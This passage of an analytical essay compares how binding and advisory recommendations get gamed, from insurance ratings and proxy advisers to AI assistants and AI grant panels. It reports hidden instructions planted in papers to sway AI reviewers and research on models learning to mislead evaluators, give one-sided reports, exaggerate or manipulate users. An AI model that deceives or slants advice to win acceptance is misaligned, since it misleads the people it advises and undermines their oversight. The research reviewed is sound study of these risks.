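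Once Drexler and Polacek took account of the interest rate on each bond, a private rating no longer helped to predict default. Investors had priced in the real risk, while the regulator's formula used the ratings unadjusted. So the same inflated rating distorted the regulator's binding use of it but had little effect on investors, for whom it was advisory. This doesn't quite show that human discretion protects against manipulation, because the investors were largely the insurers who had bought the ratings, and nobody was trying to fool them.

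A study by Columbia professors supports the same conclusion. According to Institutional Investor, it found that when bonds moved from the regulator's own assessment to a private rating, upgrades were more than four times as common as downgrades. Insurers presumably move the bonds they expect to be rated higher, so the ratio is better evidence of how insurers use the choice of assessor than of how lenient private ratings are on average.

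### Adding a veto to a binding rating

American insurance regulators have since designed a limited veto over ratings, described in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026). Staff may flag a rating that looks unreasonable, ask the insurer for information and make their own assessment. Their assessment must differ from the agency's by at least three notches before they can ask a group of regulators to set the rating aside. The insurer and the rating agency may present their arguments first, and regulators expect to use the power only in the most egregious cases.

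An insurer that gains two notches is therefore safe from the veto. If Drexler and Polacek are right that inflation averages about one notch, the veto won't affect most of it, though it may discourage much larger increases. It also gives insurers another party to persuade. Drexler and Polacek give January 2026 as the veto's start date, but KBRA, a rating agency with an interest in the matter, says in its commentary *Private Credit* that the start was delayed.

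Another measure may already have had some effect. From 2022, insurers had to give the regulator a report explaining each private rating, and from 2024 a bond without one faced a heavy capital charge. By 2025, the insurers hit hardest by the reform no longer used private ratings more than other insurers did. Drexler and Polacek consider this consistent with the tighter scrutiny. But privately rated holdings had grown tenfold over the period, to $478 billion, so the other insurers may instead have caught up.

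### Pay plans written for the advisers

Proxy advisers recommend to investment funds how to vote at company meetings. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, control almost the entire market, according to *Seven Questions About Proxy Advisors* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024). Since 2011, American companies have had to let shareholders vote on executives' pay. The funds may ignore the adviser's recommendation, and the board may keep a pay plan that shareholders reject.

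*The Economic Consequences of Proxy Advisor Say-on-Pay Voting Policies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) found that a substantial number of companies changed their pay plans before the shareholder vote, moving towards features that proxy advisers were known to favour, even though the advisers' recommendations were not binding. A board may do this if it expects substantial opposition and thinks that opposition would be damaging. The recommendations substantially influenced the votes, so the boards were right to take them seriously.

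Even low reliance can produce this behaviour. Rewriting a bonus scheme takes directors little effort, and shareholders bear most of the consequences if the new scheme is worse. Suppose a favourable recommendation reduces the chance of an embarrassing vote from 30 to 10 per cent. Reliance is then only 0.2, but a director who can reduce the risk that much by changing a few words will probably do so.

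Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the advisers' preferences are sound. If they are, a company that adopts them has improved its pay plan. On average, share prices reacted negatively to the changes, which suggests that investors thought the plans had got worse. This evidence isn't conclusive, because investors may also have taken a sudden revision as a sign that the board expected trouble.

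### What being listed first is worth

Shoppers can scroll past the first product in a list, but many don't. A high position gets a product seen first, and shoppers may also infer something about the product from its position. Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026) call these effects steering and persuasion. Their paper, *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, works out how a platform would use them to sell its more profitable product.

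In the model, product B is familiar and worth, say, 0.5 to every shopper. Product A earns the platform more than B does. A is worth 1 to a shopper it suits and 0 to anyone else, and the platform knows from its data which shoppers it suits. Suppose one shopper in five always buys whichever product comes first. The others can look at the second product, but the time and trouble of looking reduce their payoff by 0.1. Anyone who looks at A has a 20 per cent chance of finding out whether it suits her.

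Suppose first that A suits 30 per cent of shoppers and that nobody knows how the platform chooses the order. The platform does best by always listing A first. Shoppers then learn nothing from A's position, and most of those willing to look further move on to B. The 20 shoppers in 100 who never look further buy A, as do about 5 who discover that it suits them. If B had come first, nobody would have bought A, so the order decides about a quarter of the sales even though shoppers infer nothing from it.

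Now suppose that shoppers understand the algorithm. The platform can list A first for all 30 shoppers it suits and for 45 of the 70 it doesn't. A shopper who sees A first knows there is a 40 per cent chance it suits her. That is just enough for her to stop looking, because B is worth only 0.4 to her after subtracting the cost of searching further. Sales of A rise to about 68 in 100.

| Share of shoppers A suits | Algorithm | Sales of A per 100 shoppers | Average value to shoppers who never look further | Average value to the others |
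|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Hidden | 25 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 30% | Understood | 68 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 10% | Hidden | 22 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 10% | Understood | 30 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

At 30 per cent, transparency makes both groups of shoppers easier to persuade, but it still helps them because the platform has to give them some real information. At 10 per cent, the platform lists A first only for people A doesn't suit. It lists B first for everyone A does suit and a few people A doesn't. A shopper who sees B first infers that A is probably right for her and looks for it. The platform still sells A to people who take whatever comes first, and they are slightly worse off than before.

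Boleslavsky and colleagues also let the platform send a recommendation separately from the order in which it lists products. If shoppers understand how the platform chooses the recommendation, it uses the recommendation to persuade them and always lists A first. Shoppers then end up no better off than with a hidden algorithm. Transparency rules that cover only an AI assistant's stated advice could fail in a similar way if the assistant also decides which products people see.

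In this model the platform does the manipulating, but an outside seller who gets a product moved up a list gains from the same two effects. Scepticism protects shoppers only against persuasion. A funding official who reads an AI panel's ranked list from the top and runs out of time halfway down may be steered by its order even if she gives the scores no weight.

### AI assistants and AI reviewers

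Companies already try to influence what AI assistants recommend. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had used instructions to try to make assistants treat the companies as trusted sources or favour them in later answers. Users can ignore an assistant's suggestions, but an assistant often names only a few products, while a page of search results would list many more, so manipulating an assistant probably affects users' choices more than manipulating search results does. If a user lets the assistant place the order, its recommendation becomes binding. These companies evidently think the attempt is worth making, but we can't tell from their number how often it works.

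Researchers have tried something similar with peer review. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, contained hidden instructions for AI models to review them favourably. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had forbidden its reviewers to use language models to write their reviews, so officially a model's assessment should have had no effect. The organisers still declared such instructions misconduct, and compared hiding them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take it.

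Authors presumably expected some reviewers to break the rule. Hiding text also takes only a few minutes, which changes the earlier calculation of the gain from distortion. Suppose acceptance is worth €100,000 to an author, the hidden text raises the chance of a favourable AI review by 5 percentage points, and reliance on that review is only 0.1. The expected gain is €500. Cutting reliance in half would still leave €250. A 5 per cent chance of a €20,000 penalty would have an expected cost of €1,000, which exceeds the gain in either case. When distortion takes so little effort, detection and punishment may deter it more effectively than a sceptical reader does.

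One co-author defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. ICML does accept hidden instructions meant only to reveal AI use. But a trap that asks for a favourable review also benefits its author if it works, so the defence is hard to accept without other evidence.

AAAI, another large AI conference, openly used AI reviews as advice for its 2026 meeting. It gave papers an additional AI-written review without a numerical rating and left every decision to people, so there was no AI score for authors to inflate or organisers to average. But an author who distorts the AI review can still expose human reviewers to misleading arguments, which may be harder to discount than a number.

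### People who game recommendations for others

Some people manipulate recommendations without seeking anything for themselves. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people saw. Some users organise campaigns to promote creators who they think the algorithm suppresses. Nobody has to follow these recommendations, and the users who try to change them earn no money from it. The survey was small and recruited participants online, so the true share could be quite different, but the behaviour doesn't seem to be rare.

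Fedorova and colleagues model a system that learns from a limited sample of ratings and keeps only the strongest patterns. If most users like popular books and a few like obscure ones, the system may discard the minority's tastes and recommend popular books to everybody. Members of the majority can correct this by overrating an obscure book. They have to exaggerate enough for the system to pick up the minority's pattern, but not so much that it treats them as members of the minority. Within those limits, the minority gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones.

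To test whether a campaign by readers could promote obscure books, researchers trained a small language model to recommend books from records of what people had read. For one set of versions of the model, they altered the data as if 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked popular books had joined a campaign for ten obscure titles. Recommendations for the readers who might enjoy those titles improved significantly, with little effect on overall accuracy. A campaign that size is unrealistic, and the researchers chose books that deserved the help. A publisher could use the same method to push a bad book, and the false ratings would look much the same in the data.

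Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as socially undesirable behaviour that wins people outcomes they don't merit. This excludes real improvement, such as repairing a weak research method, and finding a way round an unjustified rejection. The book campaign falsifies its inputs, but it may be legitimate by this standard. An institution that treats every strategic input as an attack will punish some people for correcting its mistakes.

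### Reliance, stakes and legal status

The most useful tests come from changes within a single system. In Colombia, the cut-off stayed the same but the score became easier to manipulate, and manipulation rose sharply. In the American insurance case, the regulator had always relied on ratings, but the reform made it rely on finer distinctions, and the insurers with the most to gain reacted first. Both results fit the formula for the incentive to distort, but could not have been predicted just by classifying the systems as binding or advisory.

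Some authors hid instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, trying to influence advice that reviewers were not allowed to seek. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the incentive to manipulate advice depends on its legal status. Virginia's risk score for offenders is also consistent with the incentive depending on how much the advice affects decisions. Scoring above its cut-off added less than two months to an average sentence, and researchers found no obvious sign of tampering.

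Still, the law has a large effect on reliance. An insurer could plan around a rating because the regulator had to accept it, while an author who hides text in a paper doesn't know whether the reviewer will rely on an AI. Under a binding rule, reliance is 1 and everyone knows it. In an advisory system, outsiders have to estimate it, and they may not bother if the prize is small or the attempt takes a lot of resources. None of these cases changes the legal status of a recommendation while keeping the stakes, the resources needed to distort it and the chance of detection the same, so we can't tell from them how much difference a veto makes by itself.

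Comparing the number of known attempts would be misleading, because researchers find gaming where it leaves traces. When a system has a fixed cut-off, cheating shows up as a cluster of cases on one side of it, as in Colombia. A ranking that officials use at their own discretion has no cut-off, and a private phone call to a decision-maker leaves nothing to count. Suppose people make 100 attempts to manipulate a binding system and 100 to manipulate an advisory one. If investigators detect half of the attempts on the binding system and a tenth of those on the advisory one, the binding system will appear to attract five times as much manipulation.

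Clumsy attempts are also easier to find than skilful ones. Identical answers from 45,000 people stand out, but an official who varied the answers and spread the scores between 20 and 45 might have escaped notice. Hidden text in a research paper is easy to search for once someone thinks to look. But a paper rewritten twenty times to get a better review from a language model looks like any other polished paper, and the rewriting may even have improved it.

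## Can the adviser itself turn to persuading the decider?

The AI system that produces a recommendation can mislead the official who reads it, just as an author can try to fool an AI reviewer by hiding instructions in a paper. If officials may refuse the recommendations and the supplier's customers care how often officials follow them, the supplier can gain from making the system's reports convincing, whether or not the advice is right.

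Suppose an AI panel recommends that a foundation fund 100 projects, of which 70 would succeed and 30 would fail. For each project, the panel can send the official either a plain report that includes its doubts or a one-sided report that leaves them out.

| | Plain report | One-sided report |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations that the official accepts | 63 of 70 | 66 of 70 |
| Mistaken recommendations that she accepts | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
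| Panel's score if each acceptance earns a point | 72 | 90 |
| Panel's score if each success earns a point and each failure costs one | 54 | 42 |

The panel does better with the one-sided report if it is rewarded for acceptance, but worse if it is rewarded for outcomes. If the recommendations were binding, all 100 projects would go ahead and the outcome score would be 40 with either report. One-sided reports therefore remove most of the benefit of the veto. They also reduce the override rate from 28 to 10 per cent, which the foundation might take as a sign that the panel has improved.

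An institution can accidentally reward its panel for getting recommendations accepted. If it retrains the panel on officials' past decisions and counts every accepted recommendation as a success, training will favour whatever wording got recommendations accepted, even if the panel has no intention to deceive.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward in a simulated shop. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A customer who rates the assistant straight after a conversation is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. The researchers trained one assistant on these immediate ratings and another on ratings that simulated customers gave after learning whether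 the product met their needs.

Two hundred people then each tried one of the two assistants. Right after the conversation, they rated the assistants almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned what they had bought, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed at 3.71. The regret rate was 64 per cent with the first assistant and 23 per cent with the second. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two products had the screen resolution she required.

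These were small models in an artificial shop, where the outcome was known at once, whereas a research funder may wait years to learn whether a project worked. Liang and colleagues used simulated outcomes in training to avoid such delays. The simulation may be wrong, but the assistant's wording can't influence the simulation's errors, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

### Told to mislead, or trained to do it

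The owner of an advisory system can instruct it to favour certain products, and an auditor who reads the instructions may discover this. But if the system learned to mislead during training, its instructions may show no sign of it.

In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a model could learn to persuade the people judging it without anyone intending it. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. People then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program. After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness hardly improved. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented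 evidence.

Later work cast doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original code cut the stories so short that in about 87 per cent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The automatic judge that scored its answers during training was never given the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When the researchers supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

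They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests the damage depends on how well the judge can check the answer, and the same is probably true of an official with a veto.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, while instructing them to stay truthful. They measured five kinds of bad behaviour in each model, and the behaviour got worse in nine of the ten cases. Some of the increases were small in absolute terms. In one model, misleading claims in sales pitches rose by 57 per cent, but only from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent of pitches, and the pitches won hardly any more customers. Invented claims in social media posts nearly tripled in one model, to 4.8 per cent of posts,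 and fell in the other. The results suggest that competition tends to encourage deception, though not always.

A system can also influence people without being rewarded for it. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries made the reviews sound more positive. An official who reads an AI panel's summary in place of the application could be exposed to the same kind of bias.

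### When discounting advice invites exaggeration

An official who suspects her adviser of overselling may give its advice less weight. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) show in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* how this can lead the adviser to exaggerate more.

Suppose the official thinks a project deserves 50 points out of 100, and the adviser wants her to settle on 60. She takes a weighted average of her own figure and the adviser's. If she weights them equally, the adviser has to recommend 70. If she gives the advice only a quarter of the weight, it has to recommend 90. With a weight of w on the advice, the adviser overstates its target by

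10 × (1 − w) / w,

where 10 is the gap between her figure and the target. The target may even be the truth, in which case exaggeration leads her to the right answer. But an adviser with a dishonest target can use the same method.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, by contrast, a lower weight reduces inflation, because applicants always want a bigger award and each bit of inflation has a downside for them. Liu and Sinchaisri's adviser wants a particular decision, so it has to push harder when the official gives its advice less weight, and in the basic model pushing has no downside for the adviser.

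They also consider an adviser that is penalised for exaggerating. Suppose it minimises the squared distance between her decision and its target, plus a tenth of the square of its exaggeration. Its best exaggeration is then 10 × w(1 − w) / (w² + 0.1).

| Weight the official gives the advice | Points of exaggeration if it is free | Points of exaggeration if it is costly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
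| 0.5 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 11.5 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 8.2 |

If the adviser loses nothing by exaggerating, it always exaggerates more when the official relies less on its advice, although it can't go above 100 on a 100-point scale. If exaggerating hurts the adviser, exaggeration first rises and then falls as reliance decreases, so an official who cuts the weight on the advice from 0.9 to 0.25 makes the problem worse. A language model can write a glowing report as easily as a cautious one, so exaggeration hurts the model's owner only if somebody checks the report and penalises false claims.

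The model assumes that the official gives the advice a fixed weight and doesn't consider what the adviser is trying to achieve. If she did, she could learn only vague information from the advice, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

She might instead ask her own AI assistant for a second opinion. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the adviser can predict that opinion, perhaps by putting the same question to the same assistant. Its best recommendation is then

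r + (r − m)/a + Δ(r − s),

where r is its target, m is her initial figure, s is the assistant's figure and a is the weight she gives the adviser relative to her own view. The second term offsets her view, and the third pushes against the assistant. The number Δ rises with the chance that she will consult the assistant. It also rises at first with her trust in the assistant, but falls again once she trusts it so much that pushing back achieves little.

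Suppose the assistant also gives a figure of 50 and she weights every figure she has equally. If she always consults the assistant, the adviser recommends 80, and the average of 50, 50 and 80 is 60, the adviser's target. If she consults it half the time, the adviser's best recommendation is about 73. She then settles on 61.5 without the assistant and 57.7 with it. A second opinion therefore limits the adviser's control mainly when the adviser can't predict whether she will ask for one, or what figure the assistant will give.

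Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people on a university course. When players saw advice labelled as coming from both an official AI system and a personal AI, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the official system, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first guess in their final forecasts. The game supports the assumption that people give advice partial weight, but because the researchers set all the recommendations in advance, it doesn't show whether real AI advisers exaggerate in response. In some rounds, the official system's figure was off by exactly as much as the personal AI's, in the opposite direction. Players' average error was 24.9 in those rounds and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

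### How far can a misleading assistant move people?

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first tried to help. The second had secret instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, with 100 points if the user chose it, 50 if they chose another harmful option and none if they chose the best one. The third had the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics.

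Each participant considered three purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. They rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral assistant | Manipulative assistant | Manipulative assistant with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
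| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8 per cent with the neutral assistant and 62.3 per cent with the manipulative one. The reported effect size, a Cohen's h of 0.68, matches the figures in the table and falls between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8). The list of tactics made almost no difference to what people chose, and most people found the manipulative assistants helpful.

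Nobody in this experiment spent money or had to live with the choice. The participants played an imaginary user and compared unnamed products they couldn't look up. The assistants also knew the participants' personality test results. People might resist more when their own money is at stake, although an official judging somebody else's project from a file may be in a similar position to these participants.

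In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) paid participants according to how well they chose between two providers of the same index fund. One provider charged less for each purchase and the other charged less for managing the money, but for any given investment one was cheaper overall. Without advice, about 64 per cent chose correctly, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). The share rose to about 87 per cent when a chatbot promoted the better provider and fell to about 34 per cent when it promoted the worse one.

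The chatbot influenced participants even though real money was at stake. Some participants were told that it came from a bank that might profit from their choice, but it influenced them just as much. Human advisers who earned a commission also swayed people, though less than the chatbot did.

The university also reports that misleading advice cut correct choices from over 87 per cent to under half among people who made larger investments, and suggests that AI can mislead even financially capable people. But without advice, most people who made smaller investments chose the same provider as the larger investors, even though it was the wrong one for them. Many of the larger investors may therefore have chosen correctly by luck, which would make them easier to dissuade.

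*The Illusion of Choice* (2026) tested distorted advice and persuasion together, using assistants that look up documents before they answer. The researchers planted misleading documents, which distorted the advice, and instructed the assistants to slant the evidence, which helped persuade the user. Accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points when people made the decision and by up to 28 when AI agents made it for them. Because the two methods were combined, these figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

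After seeing new evidence, the agents corrected 93 per cent of their initial decisions and people corrected 40 per cent. But the agents also raised more false alarms about manipulation (48 per cent, against 30 per cent for people). Replacing the official with an AI agent might therefore help against some kinds of persuasion but create other weaknesses. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which small changes to how options appeared affected AI agents much more than people.

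### Google's test of its own model

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a version of the model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a version that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead. Participants considered public policies, investments or food supplements, then decided whether to act on their views, for instance by giving up part of a bonus.

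In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the first version's responses contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8 per cent of the second's. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally, and both changed them more than the cards did. In the investment task, the first version was better at strengthening views people already held, but the two were equally good at reversing views and at getting people to stake their bonus. On supplements, only the first version reversed more views than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries.

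A developer who counts only threats and appeals to guilt may therefore miss much of a model's influence, because a model can also steer people by choosing which true facts to mention, as a one-sided grant report might. The experiment also can't separate harmful influence from legitimate persuasion, since a participant might change her mind after hearing a good argument. And because the researchers gave the model its goal, the results show more about what it can do than about what it would do for a funder who gave it no such goal.

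### Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

Officials often ask an AI system to explain its recommendations so they can check them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested whether explanations help in a setting close to grant review. With MIT Solve, a programme that supports social innovators, they asked 72 experts and 156 other volunteers to screen 48 entries to a competition on health equity. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and some also saw its reasons.

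Across 3,002 decisions, explanations made the screeners rely more on the AI without improving their own judgment. Lane and colleagues also found signs that explanations led people to reject more promising but unconventional entries. An earlier report on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, found that the AI's reasons swayed experts as well as novices on subjective questions. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, when decisions were compared with an expert panel's, screeners who saw explanations did worse than those who saw only recommendations. The panel could also be wrong about some entries, since nobody yet knows which innovations will succeed.

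Explanations worked better in a lending experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), where participants acted as loan officers and saw an AI's predictions of who would repay. When an explanation showed that the AI had marked borrowers down for being female or non-white, participants were more likely to override it. This explanation gave them a fact about how the AI had reached its prediction, which they could judge for themselves, whereas a written case for rejecting an innovation mainly gives the screener more reasons to agree.

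However, when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, many looked at the predictions but avoided the explanations. According to Harvard's summary of the study, about 80 per cent looked at the predictions and 45 per cent at the explanations. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when they would have improved their decisions.

Questioning the AI may not solve the problem either. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When they challenged its answer, it typically supplied more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and reassured them, but kept its original conclusion. The researchers attribute this to training that aims to make models engaging. GPT-4 is an older model, and we can't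 tell from conversation logs how many consultants changed a correct judgment because of it. Even so, an official should probably check a doubtful claim without relying on the system that made it.

### The cost of resisting persuasion

A persuasive adviser can also do a lot of good. In the fund experiment, people who made smaller investments chose correctly 28 per cent of the time without advice and more than 74 per cent with good advice from the chatbot. Across all participants, good advice raised correct choices by 23.6 percentage points and bad advice lowered them by 29.3. At those rates, people would choose correctly more often with the chatbot than without it if it promoted the right fund more than about 55 per cent of the time.

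People also lose by ignoring good advice. Managers in the market experiment by Choo and colleagues lost this way when they wrongly suspected manipulation. In Liu and Sinchaisri's game, advice made forecasts more accurate on average in all three parts, even though players still gave much of the weight to their own guesses.

An adviser rewarded for outcomes therefore still has a reason to be persuasive when it is right. Suppose the panel in the first example could tell which of its recommendations were sound and argued hard only for those. The official would accept 66 sound recommendations and 9 mistaken ones, and the panel would score 57, compared with 54 when it used plain reports for every recommendation.

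Rewarding outcomes doesn't guarantee honest methods, though. An adviser that estimates a project deserves 60 points will still recommend 70 if it predicts that the official, who starts at 50, will settle halfway between the two scores. This works well if she chose 50 out of stubbornness. But if she chose it because a former partner had warned her about the project, the exaggeration cancels out the information that made her veto useful.

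## Which kinds of veto deter manipulation rather than redirect it?

An institution that worries about manipulation can give an official the final decision. It can also choose what she sees first, who else has a say, and what happens to people she catches manipulating. These choices matter even when a market makes the recommendation.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) considers an organisation that issues a tradable token and uses a market to decide on spending proposals. People trade two versions of the token. Trades in the first stand only if the proposal passes, and trades in the second only if it fails. The proposal passes if the first version costs at least 2 per cent more than the second.

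In the essay's example, a consultant asks for $1 million for work the organisation doesn't need. The token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. The consultant holds the price up at $1.02, overpaying by $0.04 per token. If other traders sell 10 million tokens, this costs $400,000 and leaves a profit of $600,000. Opponents would have to sell 25 million tokens to remove the profit. Many won't, because selling means swapping their stake for cash, and a holder who thinks the token is undervalued will accept a slightly harmful proposal rather than sell.

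Letting outsiders bet against the proposal would help, but the risk of losing money may deter them. Suppose a proposer wants $750,000 for a trading service and keeps the terms secret. A sceptic who sells a million tokens gains $26,000 if the deal is as bad as it looks and loses $60,000 if the secret terms are good. If she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that they are good, she expects to lose $8,400, so she stays out. Another proposer might threaten to harm the organisation if it rejects the proposal. That lowers the price of the token tied to rejection, so the proposal can pass even though traders have priced both versions of the token correctly.

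The essay therefore argues that human reviewers should reject vague or threatening proposals before trading starts, but concedes that this creates a new point of control. Reviewers could approve their own harmful proposals and block other people's. Anyone with a bad proposal would also have a reason to win over a reviewer.

One published reply calls the problem more theoretical than practical. It argues that once an organisation has paid out for nothing, people will expect it to do so again, so its token should lose much more value than the amount paid. The writer recalls a proposal that would have cost an organisation 1 or 2 per cent of its value, and says he would have valued its token 5 to 10 per cent lower if it had passed. If traders valued the consultant's token at $0.90 instead of $0.98, supporting the price while others sold 10 million tokens would cost $1.2 million, and the attack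 would fail. At $0.95 it would cost $700,000 and still be profitable. The essay's author answers that a bad approval may only reveal an existing weakness, and that many holders would keep their tokens anyway. The reply relies on one person's account of his own behaviour, so it's hard to say how large the extra discount would be.

### When rejection costs the manipulator nothing

If reviewers reject a proposal, the proposer loses only the cost of submitting it, because the organiser cancels any trades. Even if reviewers stopped nine in ten such attempts, the consultant would still expect to make $60,000, less that cost. The grant applicant in the earlier example is worse off, because he spends €10,000 on distortion before anyone decides and doesn't get it back.

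A deposit that proposers forfeit on rejection would give the consultant something to lose. If reviewers catch nine attempts in ten, a deposit of about $67,000 removes the expected profit. If they catch only half, the deposit has to be $600,000, which would also deter honest proposers who fear a mistaken rejection.

The main ways of strengthening a veto affect the two routes differently.

| Design | Distorting the recommendation | Persuading the decider | Main cost |
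|---|---|---|---|
| Decider judges before seeing the recommendation | Pays less if she sticks to her view | Little change | Time on every case |
| Evidence from a separate source | Pays less if the manipulator can't influence the source | Harder to do with false claims | Time, and some good advice rejected |
| Several deciders | Depends on how they use the recommendation | Harder if all must agree, easier if one is enough | More staff |
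| Review of a random sample | Pays less if cheats face a penalty | Pays less if a second person checks her decisions | False accusations |
| Occasional random choice | Removes a neutral forecaster's reason to lie, if scores are adjusted | Pays slightly less | Some worse choices |
| Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting | Pays less if she follows advice less readily | Little change, as a persuader can supply the reasons | Time, and some good advice rejected |
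| Limits on contact | No change | Harder | Loss of true information |
| Payment by outcome | Pays less if she checks more carefully | Bribes cost more, but deceit can still work | Long delays |

### Judging the case first

A wrong recommendation can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

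One remedy is to have officials record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) with 150 people who read witness statements in three criminal cases. A supposed AI system assessed the defendant's guilt in each case and was wrong about the last one. There, 66.2 per cent of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the wrong assessment first.

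The people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or change their own judgement. Only 43.2 per cent then gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2 per cent. Only ten of the 74 adopted the AI's answer, while 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, halfway between the answer the evidence supported and the AI's. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found that the advantage of judging first disappeared once people saw the wrong assessment.

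Showing the advice more selectively may help. In an experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their own answer. They kept their answer 84 per cent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but only 41 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than people who received advice in the ordinary way.

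*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on such methods and finds that they reduce blind acceptance more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off tasks. But three of them failed with 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The review reports no known test against a manipulative AI in a long conversation.

Judging first also takes time. The eye specialists in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) considered a design that showed them the original images before the AI's assessment, but, as the title suggests, time was short. An institution might save time by sending people only the cases where the AI has low confidence, but people may then copy its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's suggestions for 122 low-confidence questions raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right but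 did not significantly raise it where the model was wrong.

The AI's advice should also be shielded from the official's opinion. According to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), what doctors tell an AI can make its advice more accurate or more harmful. An official who shares her first impression with a panel may get it back as a recommendation and mistake that for confirmation.

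### Bringing in someone else

If people defer to an AI's answer when they see it, an institution can withhold it from them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a method in which one person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. Using more than 41,000 recorded human judgments on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos, the paper calculated that this method would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's answer as advice.

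The tiebreaker method does better than advice because people accept too little good advice. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time, whereas people who received its answer as advice switched to it only 34 per cent of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tiebreaker rejected its answer 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who received advice. Overall, the tiebreaker method was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. On these figures, it is more accurate than advice if the AI is right more than about 53 per cent of the time.

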